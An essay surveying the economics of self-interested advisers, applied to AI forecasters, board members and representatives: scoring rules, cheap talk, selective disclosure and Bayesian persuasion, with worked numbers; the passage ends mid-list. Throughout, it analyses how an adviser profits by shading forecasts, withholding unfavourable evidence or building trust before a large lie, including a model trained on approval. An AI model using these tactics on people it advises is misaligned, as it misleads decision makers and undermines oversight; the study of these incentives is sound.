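# Incentives for AI Agents to Persuade Rather Than Predict in Collective Decisions

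## When a forecaster cares about the decision

Groups that have to choose under uncertainty often ask for a forecast first. A city council deciding whether to build a flood barrier, for example, wants to know how likely a flood is. Increasingly, an AI system supplies the forecast or takes part in the deliberation that follows. An adviser that gains more from influencing the decision than from being accurate has a reason to shape the group's beliefs instead of reporting its own. Economists and computer scientists first studied this problem with human experts.

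In the basic setting, an adviser, human or AI, has private information and holds a belief about some event. It reports a forecast to a decision maker, which may be one person or a whole group. The decision maker then chooses by a fixed decision rule, for example "approve the project if the forecast of success is at least 50%". Once it is known whether the event happened, the decision maker pays the adviser according to the forecast's accuracy. The adviser may also have an outside stake, meaning whatever it gains or loses from the decision apart from that payment.

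Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a small-town mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain passes some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony moves indoors. Boutilier points out that most earlier work on paying forecasters had assumed that they care only about their score.

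### Predicting, persuading and lying

An adviser predicts when it reports its belief regardless of what the report will lead to, and persuades when it chooses the report for its effect on the decision. One way to tell the difference is to change the decision rule while keeping the evidence fixed. If the mayor raises her threshold for moving the ceremony indoors from 30% to 60%, and the forecaster's number rises with it although the weather charts are the same, the forecaster is persuading. A single report rarely shows which the adviser is doing, because the honest report is often also the one that serves the adviser's interest. A forecaster who wants the ceremony indoors and believes that rain is 90% likely will say 90%, and so will a forecaster who has the same belief but no stake in the decision.

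An adviser can persuade by lying, meaning reporting a belief it does not hold, but it can also persuade by choosing which true statements to report. Suppose a decision maker initially gives a project a 40% chance of success, and an adviser has read two independent studies, one of which doubles the odds of success while the other halves them. The studies cancel out, so the adviser also believes 40%. If the adviser reports only the favourable study, and describes it accurately, a trusting decision maker moves from 40% to odds of 4 to 3, or about 57%, and approves the project.

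### What a false forecast costs

Unlike selective truth, a false number is not hard to penalize, and the method for doing so goes back to weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that a badly chosen scoring scale would lead forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out what a scale rewards than to predict the weather. Brier's remedy was to score a probability forecast by its squared distance from what happened.

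Write r for the reported probability and x for the outcome, with x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A quadratic payment is then b(1 − (r − x)²), where b sets the scale of the money. An adviser who believes that the event has probability q expects a squared error of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this identity to prove in one line that an adviser does best under the rule by reporting honestly. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (r − q)² is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. An adviser who believes q but reports r therefore loses b(r − q)² on average compared with reporting q.

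A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if the forecaster's payment is highest on average when it reports its true belief. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report earns less on average. The quadratic rule is one of many strictly proper rules. Another, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), is the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under any of these rules, reporting its true belief is sure to be the forecaster's best choice only if the report affects nothing else it cares about.

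The proviso fails when the adviser has an outside stake in the decision. Suppose approval requires a forecast of at least 0.5, the adviser believes the probability of success is 0.4, and b is 100. If the adviser reports 0.4, it receives 64 if the project would succeed and 84 if it would fail, for an expected payment of 76. If it reports 0.5, it receives 75 in both cases. Lying lowers the expected payment by only 1, so any stake in approval above 1 makes lying worthwhile, even though the payment for accuracy is about 75 times as large as a stake of that size. The stake only has to exceed the expected payment lost by lying, which is small for a lie of ten percentage points. This example assumes that the decision maker learns the outcome either way; payment is harder when a rejected project leaves nothing to observe.

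The general case follows directly. Let the threshold be t and let approval be worth s to the adviser. If its belief q is already at or above t, it has nothing to gain from a false report. If q is below t, the cheapest report that wins approval is t itself, and this costs b(t − q)². Lying pays when s is larger than that cost, which is to say when

t − q < √(s/b).

An adviser who wants the project approved reports t for every belief within √(s/b) below the threshold, t. An adviser who wants it rejected reports just under t for every belief within the same distance above the threshold. With b at 100 and the threshold at 0.5, the ranges of misreported beliefs are as follows.

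| Stake in approval | Width of the window | Beliefs the adviser reports as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.50 | everything below 0.50 |

Because of the square root, the decision maker must quadruple the payment to halve the window, and no finite payment closes it. A quadratic penalty is almost flat near the truth, so small lies barely reduce the adviser's expected payment. Boutilier finds the same square root for a wider class of smooth payments. In that setting, the decision maker tries to cancel the adviser's stake with a compensation rule, a payment reduced by whatever the adviser gains from the decision. If the decision maker knows that gain only to within some margin of error, the possible misreport grows with the square root of the margin.

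If the decision maker sets the threshold at the point where it is indifferent between approving and rejecting, a lie told from just below the threshold does it little harm, because the two choices are worth almost the same there. The harm grows as the window widens. An adviser who does not know the threshold cannot tailor a report to it. In Boutilier's analysis, keeping the rule secret therefore reduces the incentive to misreport but does not remove it, because the adviser can still guess.

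Many decisions have no threshold. In the running example of *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023), a city spends on flood barriers in proportion to the average forecast of its experts. Suppose there is a single expert, paid by the quadratic rule, who would gain an extra k if the forecast rose from 0 to 1. The expert does best by overstating by k/(2b). When k is 20 and b is 100, the expert overstates every forecast by ten percentage points, up to the ceiling of 1, rather than only those within a window of beliefs. Wüthrich and colleagues prove more generally that no finite budget can guarantee a decision free of manipulation if the decision responds at all to the advisers' beliefs and the designer knows only a limit on the size of their stakes.

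### Two sources of the motive

Wüthrich and colleagues distinguish outside stakes that are intrinsic to the adviser from those that a third party creates. A climate scientist who owns property that a nearby barrier would devalue has an intrinsic reason to understate the flood risk. A scientist who owns no such property may still take a construction company's bribe to overstate it. The distinction affects the remedy because a third party will pay a bribe only if the result is worth the price. A decision maker with a large enough budget for accuracy payments can make bribery unprofitable, and Wüthrich and colleagues do find conditions under which manipulation disappears when the stake comes from a bribe.

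Payment for accuracy can give an adviser a reason to influence the event, even without an outside stake. Under the quadratic rule, an honest adviser's expected payment is b(1 − q(1 − q)). If b is 100, that is 76 when the event has a 40% chance and 91 when it has a 10% chance, because near-certain events are easier to forecast well. An adviser who can lower the chance from 40% to 10% therefore raises the expected payment by 15 without lying. Wüthrich and colleagues describe a case from earlier literature in which a software employee predicts that a product will ship late and then works to make sure it does. Sometimes the forecast alone can change the event's probability, which is why some researchers worry more about scores that reward influence than about outside stakes.

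Paying more by raising b has opposite effects on the two motives. It narrows the range in which an outside stake makes lying profitable, but it also multiplies the reward for making events predictable. When b is 400, the same push from 40% to 10% earns 60.

### Where AI systems already take part

Scored forecasting has the longest public record. In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and offered $50,000 in prizes to outside bot makers. On the 99 questions that both sides answered, a team of leading bots finished 1.25 points behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. These results give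 decision makers good reason to consult such systems. But the tournament's forecasts aren't used to make a decision, so it measures how well bots predict when they have little reason to persuade.

AI systems also trade in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price can serve as a forecast. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade contracts on Kalshi, one of the largest of these markets (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The customer describes a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves them before any trade. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six language models traded with real money from 12 January to 9 March 2026 and lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while their losses on Polymarket, a rival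 market, averaged 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that such returns reflect timing and bet size as well as accuracy. Their benchmark therefore takes questions from Polymarket but has AI agents submit sealed probabilities, which it grades with proper scoring rules.

It is rarer for an AI system to have a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, an AI system, had joined the board of directors of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, and described it as independent and as having voting rights. SKAI draws on internal documents and on board decisions since 2008. It first took part in a meeting in October 2025, chaired by the prime minister, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), and the fund's page *Board of Directors* lists it alongside seven people. In the terms used above, b is zero for an ordinary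 vote, because board members are not rewarded for voting accurately, so even a tiny stake in the decision can determine how a member votes.

AI systems can also stand in for members of a group making a decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to speak for individual people in groups of three to five seeking consensus on British political questions. Each participant writes an opinion, a second AI system drafts a common statement, the participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. A representative is supposed to bring someone's preferences into this process, so an outside stake in the decision is part of its job.

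*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tests debate between AI systems in experiments. Two systems argue opposite sides of a factual claim about COVID-19 or climate change before human judges who hold strong prior beliefs. The debate is intended to lead the judges to the truth, although each system is assigned to defend its own side.

### How a stake reaches an AI system

An AI adviser has a stake if something in the way people build or direct it favours one decision over another, whether or not the system wants anything.

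The most obvious way for an AI forecaster to acquire a stake in a decision is through its operator's goals. Grigera Naón reports that Public's agents cannot trade outside the conditions their customers have approved. This protects customers from unintended trades, but it doesn't protect a group that reads the market price as a forecast, because a customer with an interest in the group's decision could approve conditions that serve that interest. At Samruk-Kazyna, the fund itself introduced the "independent" AI board member, which runs on a supercomputer owned by a company in the fund's portfolio.

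Instructions can create a stake within a single conversation, as when a debater is assigned a side to defend. A large enough budget deters a briber because bribes cost money, but an operator can write a preference into a prompt for free. An AI adviser under instruction may therefore be closer to the property owner with an intrinsic stake than to the expert weighing a bribe, and no finite budget is enough when the stake is intrinsic.

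Training is the least visible way to give a forecaster a stake in the decision. Suppose a developer rewards a model with the quadratic score at a b of 100 and adds 3 points whenever the user accepts the model's recommendation. If the recommendation is always to approve, the formula gives a window of √0.03, or about 17 percentage points, and a model that maximised this reward would report any belief between roughly 33% and 50% as 50%. Real training rewards are seldom so explicit, but many include people's approval in some form. The drafting system used by Jarrett and colleagues learned to write statements that would win the most approval from the group, though they note that nobody trained it to push a particular view. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models act on stakes like these.

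Payments for accuracy also affect a bot only through its design, instructions or training. In a forecasting tournament, the prize money goes to the people who build the bots, so it makes a bot more honest only if they pass the incentive on.

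## What an interested adviser reveals when it cannot bind itself

Much advice comes with no payment for accuracy, so the adviser loses nothing by reporting a false number. A decision maker that follows a fixed rule and takes every report at face value is easy to mislead. A decision maker that knows about the adviser's stake can discount what it hears, but an adviser that expects the discount can exaggerate further. To find where this escalation stops, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only its own strategy.

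How much the decision maker learns in equilibrium depends mainly on whether the adviser can lie. In cheap talk, messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, and nobody can check them. In verifiable disclosure, the adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In both, the adviser chooses what to say after learning the facts and cannot bind itself to a policy beforehand.

### Messages that nobody can check

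Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of that model as a benchmark for language models. Suppose a city is deciding what share a of its available budget, from 0 to 1, to spend on a flood barrier. The right share for the city is ω, and beforehand every value of ω is equally likely. The adviser learns ω and sends a message, and the city then chooses a. The city loses (a − ω)² and the adviser loses (a − ω − d)², where d is the adviser's bias and both sides know it. An adviser with friends in the construction trade, for example, might want the city to spend d more than is good for it.

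Full honesty is not an equilibrium. Suppose d is 0.12, the adviser reports ω truthfully, and the city believes it. An adviser who knows that the right amount is 0.40 can then report 0.52 and get exactly the spending it wants. If the city subtracts 0.12 from every report, the adviser does best by adding 0.24. Under any code that lets the city work out ω exactly, the adviser prefers to send the message for ω + 0.12.

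Vagueness solves the problem of exaggeration, because an adviser that can only exaggerate by a lot will often prefer not to exaggerate at all. Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that in equilibrium the adviser divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

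The lengths of the intervals follow from a single condition. Let an interval of length L end at the boundary z, and let the next one, of length M, begin there. A city that knows only the interval does best to spend its midpoint, which is z − L/2 for the lower interval and z + M/2 for the upper one. An adviser who knows that ω is exactly z must find these two amounts equally good, since otherwise advisers just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. The adviser's ideal is z + d, and its loss depends only on the distance from that ideal. The two distances are therefore equal:

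d + L/2 = M/2 − d, which gives M = L + 4d.

Each interval is longer than the last by four times the bias. If there are N intervals and the first has length L₁, the lengths add up to N·L₁ + 2dN(N − 1), and this sum has to equal 1. Hence

L₁ = (1 − 2dN(N − 1)) / N.

The first interval must have a positive length, so N can only be as large as the condition 2dN(N − 1) < 1 allows.

With d at 0.12, two intervals are possible but three are not, because 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 1 = 0.48 is below 1 and 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 = 1.44 is above it. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.74. The adviser says only "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the city spends 0.13 or 0.63. If the right amount is 0.26, the adviser would like the city to spend 0.38, which is 0.25 from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the two messages, as required. If the right amount is 0.20, the adviser would like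 0.32, which is 0.19 from the lower amount and 0.31 from the higher one, so it truthfully says "below".

| Bias d | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Reduction in the city's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

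The intervals are short at the bottom of the scale and long at the top. An adviser that wants more spending can be precise when it recommends little, because few advisers with different information would want to make the same recommendation. When it recommends a lot, the city can believe only a vague claim.

A bias of a quarter of the scale is enough to prevent any communication. An adviser that wants a project approved whatever the facts also can't communicate anything useful, because it would send any message that led to approval in every case, and the decision maker could learn nothing from that message. The weather forecaster with a kickback from the banquet hall would always predict rain if nobody paid for accuracy, and a mayor who knew of the kickback would ignore the forecast.

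The formula gives the most that cheap talk can convey. An equilibrium also always exists in which the adviser's messages are unrelated to the facts and the city ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show, under further assumptions, that before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. At a bias of 0.12, the adviser's average loss is 0.098 when the city learns nothing, 0.050 with two intervals, and 0.014 if the city could learn everything. The adviser would therefore gain from binding itself to honesty in advance, but if it could only promise honesty, it would break the promise once it knew the facts.

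The city might do better to let the adviser decide. An adviser with a bias of 0.12 would overspend by 0.12 every time, for a squared loss of 0.0144, whereas the city's average loss when it listens and then decides is 0.0352. Kartik (2008) reports in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that Dessein proved in 2002 that delegation beats cheap talk in this model whenever the bias is small enough for cheap talk to convey anything.

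The city may not get better advice by having some knowledge of its own. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives the decision maker an imperfect but unbiased signal and shows that this can make the adviser's messages less informative. If the truth is just above the boundary and the adviser says "above 0.26", a city with its own rough estimate will spend less than 0.63, because the estimate moves its spending closer to the truth. Overclaiming is then less likely to overshoot what the adviser wants, so more advisers do it, and the boundary moves down until "above" covers almost everything.

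### How people play the game

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who told the receiver a number, which could be false. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the number drawn, and senders earned most when the action exceeded it by d. No two people played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation, and after each round both players saw everything that had happened.

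The experimenters chose four values of d so that the most informative equilibrium ranged from complete honesty to no communication. They measured information by correlation, which is 1 when two quantities move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Bias d | What the sender reveals in theory | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Secret number and action: predicted, actual |
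|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact number | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | "1 or 3", or "5, 7 or 9" | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | "1", or "3, 5, 7 or 9" | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.21 |

As predicted, messages became less informative as interests diverged. But wherever the theory predicts vague messages, the actual messages were more informative than it allows, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication.

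This extra honesty did not help the receivers. When d was 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.59 points a round. Actual receivers averaged 65.84, while senders earned 36.89 instead of the predicted 29.46. The messages contained information, but the receivers relied on them too much. In one set of results, when the message was "5", the secret number was 1 almost 44% of the time and averaged 3.25. Receivers could have benefited from that message by choosing a number about two lower.

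Players did not correct the mistake with experience either. Over a session of 31 rounds, Cai and Wang found no clear trend towards the equilibrium. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of the players to a consistent type, such as senders who always told the truth, senders who named the action they wanted, and receivers who believed whatever they heard. A mixture of these types, with some random error, reproduced the average results quite well.

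Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication when they repeated a five-number version of the game in Taiwan, although play was closer to the equilibrium in a simpler three-number game. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that 25 years of experiments give good support to the prediction that diverging interests reduce communication, but little or none to the predicted intervals. Across these experiments, senders tend to add something to the true number, which is not an equilibrium strategy and lets receivers infer more than the theory predicts. The theory therefore predicts how advice responds to a conflict of interest better than it predicts what a particular adviser will say.

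### What a cost of lying changes

Human advisers usually have reasons not to lie. An audit may expose them, false accounts take work to produce, and experiments suggest that some people dislike lying. Kartik adds a penalty for lying to the cheap-talk model to represent such deterrents. In the worked version, an adviser that claims r when the truth is ω incurs a penalty of c(r − ω)², where c sets how heavy the penalty is.

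The quadratic payment for accuracy has the same effect, with its scale b corresponding to c. Kartik adds a decision maker who expects exaggeration and corrects for it.

As a result, almost every adviser exaggerates and almost nobody is fooled. In the flood barrier example, with a bias of 0.12 and c equal to 0.25, an adviser who knows that the right amount is 0.30 claims about 0.66 in the equilibrium that Kartik singles out. The city knows how much such advisers exaggerate, so it spends 0.30. The adviser incurs a penalty for lying and gains nothing from it, but it keeps exaggerating because the city would take an honest claim of 0.30 to mean that the truth was about 0.08.

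An adviser cannot exaggerate beyond the top of the scale. In the same example, every adviser whose true figure is above about 0.56 claims 1, and the city spends 0.78 in all those cases. Kartik proves that some advisers with different true figures will still make the same claim however high the cost of lying, provided that the scale has an upper limit and the truthful message has the lowest cost. The share of cases affected shrinks towards zero as the cost of lying rises.

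Even a modest cost of lying helps the decision maker a great deal. The city's average squared loss in this example is about 0.007, a fifth of its loss under cheap talk and half its loss if it let the adviser decide. Kartik calculates that once c reaches 0.25, asking for advice beats delegation at any bias. With a cost of lying, advisers who are too biased for cheap talk can also convey some information, as long as their bias is below 0.25 + c.

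The chance that a listener is gullible can also restrain an adviser, because a wild exaggeration, if taken literally, may lead to more spending than even the adviser wants. Kartik shows that a 20% chance of a credulous listener has the same effect as a c of 0.25, except that the claim with the smallest penalty is the adviser's own ideal, ω + d, instead of the truth, so it limits exaggeration without rewarding honesty.

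Reputation also gives an adviser a reason not to mislead. In Kartik's example, a stock analyst's bank does business with the company under review. The bank wants clients to buy the shares, but the analyst's future reputation depends on being right. The more that reputation is worth, the more the analyst stands to lose by misleading clients.

Reputation has a weakness that an audit with fixed penalties lacks, as Joel Sobel showed in a 1985 model of credibility. In the model, the decision maker does not know whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy may give accurate advice for a while so that it will be believed later. Suppose an adviser could gain 1 by misleading the decision maker on each of nine small decisions and 20 on a large tenth one, and that the decision maker stops listening after the first lie it discovers. The adviser does best to be honest on the first nine and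 lie on the tenth. A good record on small decisions is therefore weak evidence that an adviser will be honest on a large one.

### Evidence that the adviser can withhold but not fake

An adviser that cannot lie, or would lose too much by lying to try it, can still keep quiet. Kartik traces the analysis of this case to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. They concluded that, under the right conditions, a sceptical decision maker learns everything the adviser knows, even when their interests are entirely opposed.

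Suppose now the adviser wants as much spending as possible and has an engineer's signed estimate of the right amount, between 0 and 1. The city knows the adviser has an estimate, and the adviser can either show it or say nothing.

1. If no adviser ever showed its estimate, silence would tell the city nothing, and the city would spend the average, 0.5. Any adviser with an estimate above 0.5 would then do better to show it.
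2. Once those advisers show their estimates, silence means an estimate between 0 and 0.5, and the city responds to silence by spending 0.25. Advisers with estimates between 0.25 and 0.5 now want to show theirs.
3. Silence then means less than 0.25, and the city spends 0.125. The next group of advisers speaks up, and so on.

At each step, the silent adviser with the best estimate reveals it to avoid being judged by the silent group's average, which lowers the average for those who remain. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends only when silence implies the worst possible estimate.

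This kind of scepticism also protects against an adviser who reports only the favourable one of two studies. The selective report raises a trusting decision maker's estimate from 40% to 57%, but a sceptic who knows that there were two studies concludes that the other was unfavourable and returns to 40%.

Unravelling requires that showing the evidence is free, that the decision maker is sure the adviser has it, and that the decision maker draws the right conclusion from silence. If any of these conditions fails, some bad news can stay hidden.

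*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the first two obstacles in a single theory. The cost of disclosure may come from verifying the evidence or from the harm done when competitors see it. Suppose showing its estimate costs the adviser 0.05. Advisers with estimates below 0.10 then stay silent, and the city responds to silence by spending the average of those estimates, 0.05. An adviser with an estimate of exactly 0.10 gets 0.05 either way, because showing the estimate brings 0.10 minus the cost. When all estimates are equally likely, as here, the adviser conceals any estimate below twice the cost.

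Doubt about whether the adviser has any evidence does more damage. Let p be the probability that it has none, a fact it cannot prove. An adviser with a bad estimate can now hide among advisers who have nothing to show. An equation that Bertomeu and colleagues adapt from earlier work gives the threshold below which the adviser stays silent. When all estimates are equally likely, it reduces to

√p / (1 + √p).

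If the city thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser has no estimate, the adviser can hide the worst 9% of estimates. At 5% it can hide the worst 18%, at 20% the worst 31%, and at 50% the worst 41%. Small doubts have a large effect because the share it can hide depends on the square root of that chance.

The adviser with two studies benefits from the same doubt. Suppose a study is favourable with probability 2/3 if the project would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A decision maker who sees one favourable study, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the adviser had a second, puts the probability of success at about 53%. That is lower than a trusting decision maker's 57%, but still above an approval threshold of 50%.

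Costs do not always lead to concealment, however. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive a fixed cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because silence then suggests something so bad that even an adviser with poor results prefers to pay to disclose them. They also find many negative surprises in the earnings forecasts that managers choose to publish, which a model with one known cost would rule out. They attribute these surprises to costs that differ between companies in ways investors cannot see.

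The third condition fails when people are not suspicious enough of silence. In a simple disclosure game that Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when they saw nothing. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes the senders' behaviour as the best response to this lack of scepticism, which arose because receivers partly overlooked the link between what a sender knew and what it chose to show.

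A few trusting people are enough to stop unravelling. Suppose the city spends the average of what its council members propose. A fifth of the members treat the adviser's silence as no news and propose 0.5, while the others reason correctly. The adviser then gains by hiding every estimate below one sixth, and the sceptical members cannot prevent this even though they know about it.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, so practice may correct the problem. But Cai and Wang's receivers saw the truth after every round of cheap talk and did not clearly improve. Even if practice does help, a council that builds one flood barrier in a generation gets little of it.

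### Checkable and uncheckable advice from an AI system

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right model for language models that give advice, because they speak after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. This fits a system that gives a judgement without supporting evidence. If an AI adviser reports a 40% chance of flooding, nobody can tell from the number alone whether the evidence supports it. The decision maker should then expect to learn less the more the system's interests differ from their own, and nothing if the system favours one option regardless of the facts. If someone scores the forecasts and the developer uses the scores in training, Kartik's model, in which lying carries a penalty, fits better.

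When an adviser works from documents the decision maker can open, its advice is closer to verifiable disclosure. For example, the human directors of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund could in principle read the documents that SKAI, the fund's AI board member, uses. If they do, they can catch a false quotation, but they are less likely to notice that SKAI left out a relevant document. A language model can also invent a source, so a citation counts as evidence only if someone is able and willing to check it.

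Most real advice mixes claims that can be checked with claims that cannot. A system might cite five reports and then give an overall probability. The decision maker can check what the reports say and, in part, how the system selected them, but not how much weight it gave each one. The decision maker can rely on scepticism when judging the contents and selection of the reports, but the probability is cheap talk unless the system faces some penalty for being wrong.

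The formula for doubt about evidence suggests which records are worth keeping. When a system searches the web, the decision maker has good reason to be unsure whether it found an unfavourable study, so p is high. A complete log of what the system retrieved, kept by someone other than its operator, lowers p. If p falls from 50% to 1%, all findings are equally likely, and readers treat an omission as bad news, the system can safely omit only the worst 9% of possible findings instead of the worst 41%.

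## Bayesian persuasion of one decision maker and of a group of voters

The adviser in the flood barrier example would gain from binding itself to honesty before it learned the facts. Economists call this commitment. If the adviser could commit to any policy, it would often do better with one that is honest only some of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the best such policy. In its model, the adviser first chooses how likely it is to send each message in each possible situation, and the decision maker sees this policy. The adviser must then send whatever message the policy produces, even when it would prefer another. The decision maker understands what the adviser wants and revises its beliefs correctly, using Bayes' rule.

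Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers can describe an adviser who wants a council to approve a project. The project is good with probability 0.3, and the adviser wants it approved whether or not it is good. The council approves it if it believes the probability that the project is good is at least 0.5. Without advice, the council rejects every project and is right 70% of the time. If the adviser always revealed the truth, the council would approve 30% of projects.

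The adviser's best policy is to recommend every good project and three in seven bad ones. Out of 100 projects, it recommends all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended project is therefore good with probability exactly 0.5, and the council approves it. The council knows that the other 40 projects are bad and rejects them. Approval rises from 30% to 60%, even though the council knows both that only 30% of projects are good and how the adviser chooses.

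If the adviser recommended one more bad project, fewer than half of the recommended projects would be good, and the council would stop following its recommendations. At exactly one half, the council is indifferent, and in the model an indifferent council does what the adviser wants. Without that assumption, the adviser could recommend slightly fewer bad projects and get almost the same result.

The council gains nothing from this advice. It correctly approves 30 projects and correctly rejects 40, so it is right 70% of the time, the same as if it rejected every project. The recommendations contain information, but the adviser uses all of it to win approvals.

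### The concave closure

A decision maker that reasons correctly cannot expect its own beliefs to rise on average. Its posteriors, meaning the probabilities it holds after each possible message, must average to the prior, the probability it held before. In the example, the council ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the adviser can choose a policy that produces any distribution of posteriors, provided that they average to the prior. The adviser therefore looks for the distribution that gives it the highest expected utility.

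The solution can be read from a graph of the adviser's payoff against the decision maker's belief. In the example, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. If the adviser splits the prior between two beliefs, its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The highest average payoff it can achieve is the height at the prior of the concave closure, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. In the example, the concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its height along this line is twice the prior, or 0.6 when the prior is 0.3. For any prior p below the approval threshold t, the highest possible approval rate is p/t.

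The adviser stays silent if the payoff curve is concave (bends downwards throughout), because splitting the prior only loses value. Full disclosure is best if the curve is convex (bends upwards throughout).

Commitment therefore has a very different effect on the flood barrier, where spending rises smoothly with the city's estimate. The adviser does best by committing to full honesty, however large its bias. It wants the city to spend d more than the right amount, so its average loss is d² plus the average squared error of the city's estimate. The adviser can't change d², but full honesty removes the error. In cheap talk, where the adviser can't commit, a bias of 0.25 ends all communication.

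This result assumes that the adviser's ideal changes with the facts as much as the city's does. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist whose ideal policy moves by only α for each unit that the right policy moves. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if α is above one half and nothing if it is below.

### How a decision maker can get better advice

If a council could commit to a stricter threshold, the adviser would be more selective. The table shows the adviser's best response for 100 projects, of which 30 are good.

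| Approval threshold | Bad projects recommended | Projects approved | How often the council is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 40 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 33 | 97% |

The council has to be able to keep to the rule. If its threshold were 0.75 and the adviser brought it a project with a 60% chance of success, the council would be tempted to approve. One remedy is to let somebody else decide. Alonso and Câmara (2016) point out in *Persuading Voters* that a single decision maker may do better by handing the decision to someone harder to convince.

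Independent evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the council has its own test of each project, which gives the correct answer 60% of the time. The test alone would never lead the council to approve a project, because even a favourable result raises the probability of success only from 30% to 39%. But a council that believes a recommended project is 50% likely to be good will reject it after an unfavourable test. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, the adviser's best response is to recommend fewer bad projects, so that a recommended project is 60% likely to be good. An unfavourable test then lowers the probability to exactly 50%, and the council still approves. The council is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, even though the test result never changes its decision. A decision maker's own information can make advice worse in cheap talk, but here it improves the advice because the adviser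 has to persuade a council that might otherwise refuse.

### Private messages to a committee

If everyone in a group sees the same message and has the same threshold, the adviser can treat the group as a single person. Private messages give the adviser more ways to influence the vote. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, consider a committee of three that approves a proposal by majority. Each member wants to approve only good proposals. The prior probability that the proposal is good is 0.3, and each member votes in favour if they believe that probability is at least 0.5.

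A public recommendation wins approval 60% of the time, as before. Suppose instead that the adviser sends each member a separate message, and that the members vote on their own beliefs without thinking about one another. The highest approval rate follows from a count of messages:

1. If the proposal is good, the adviser tells all three members to approve.
2. If it is bad, each member can hear "approve" with probability at most 3/7. Any more often, and the message would no longer raise that member's belief to 0.5.
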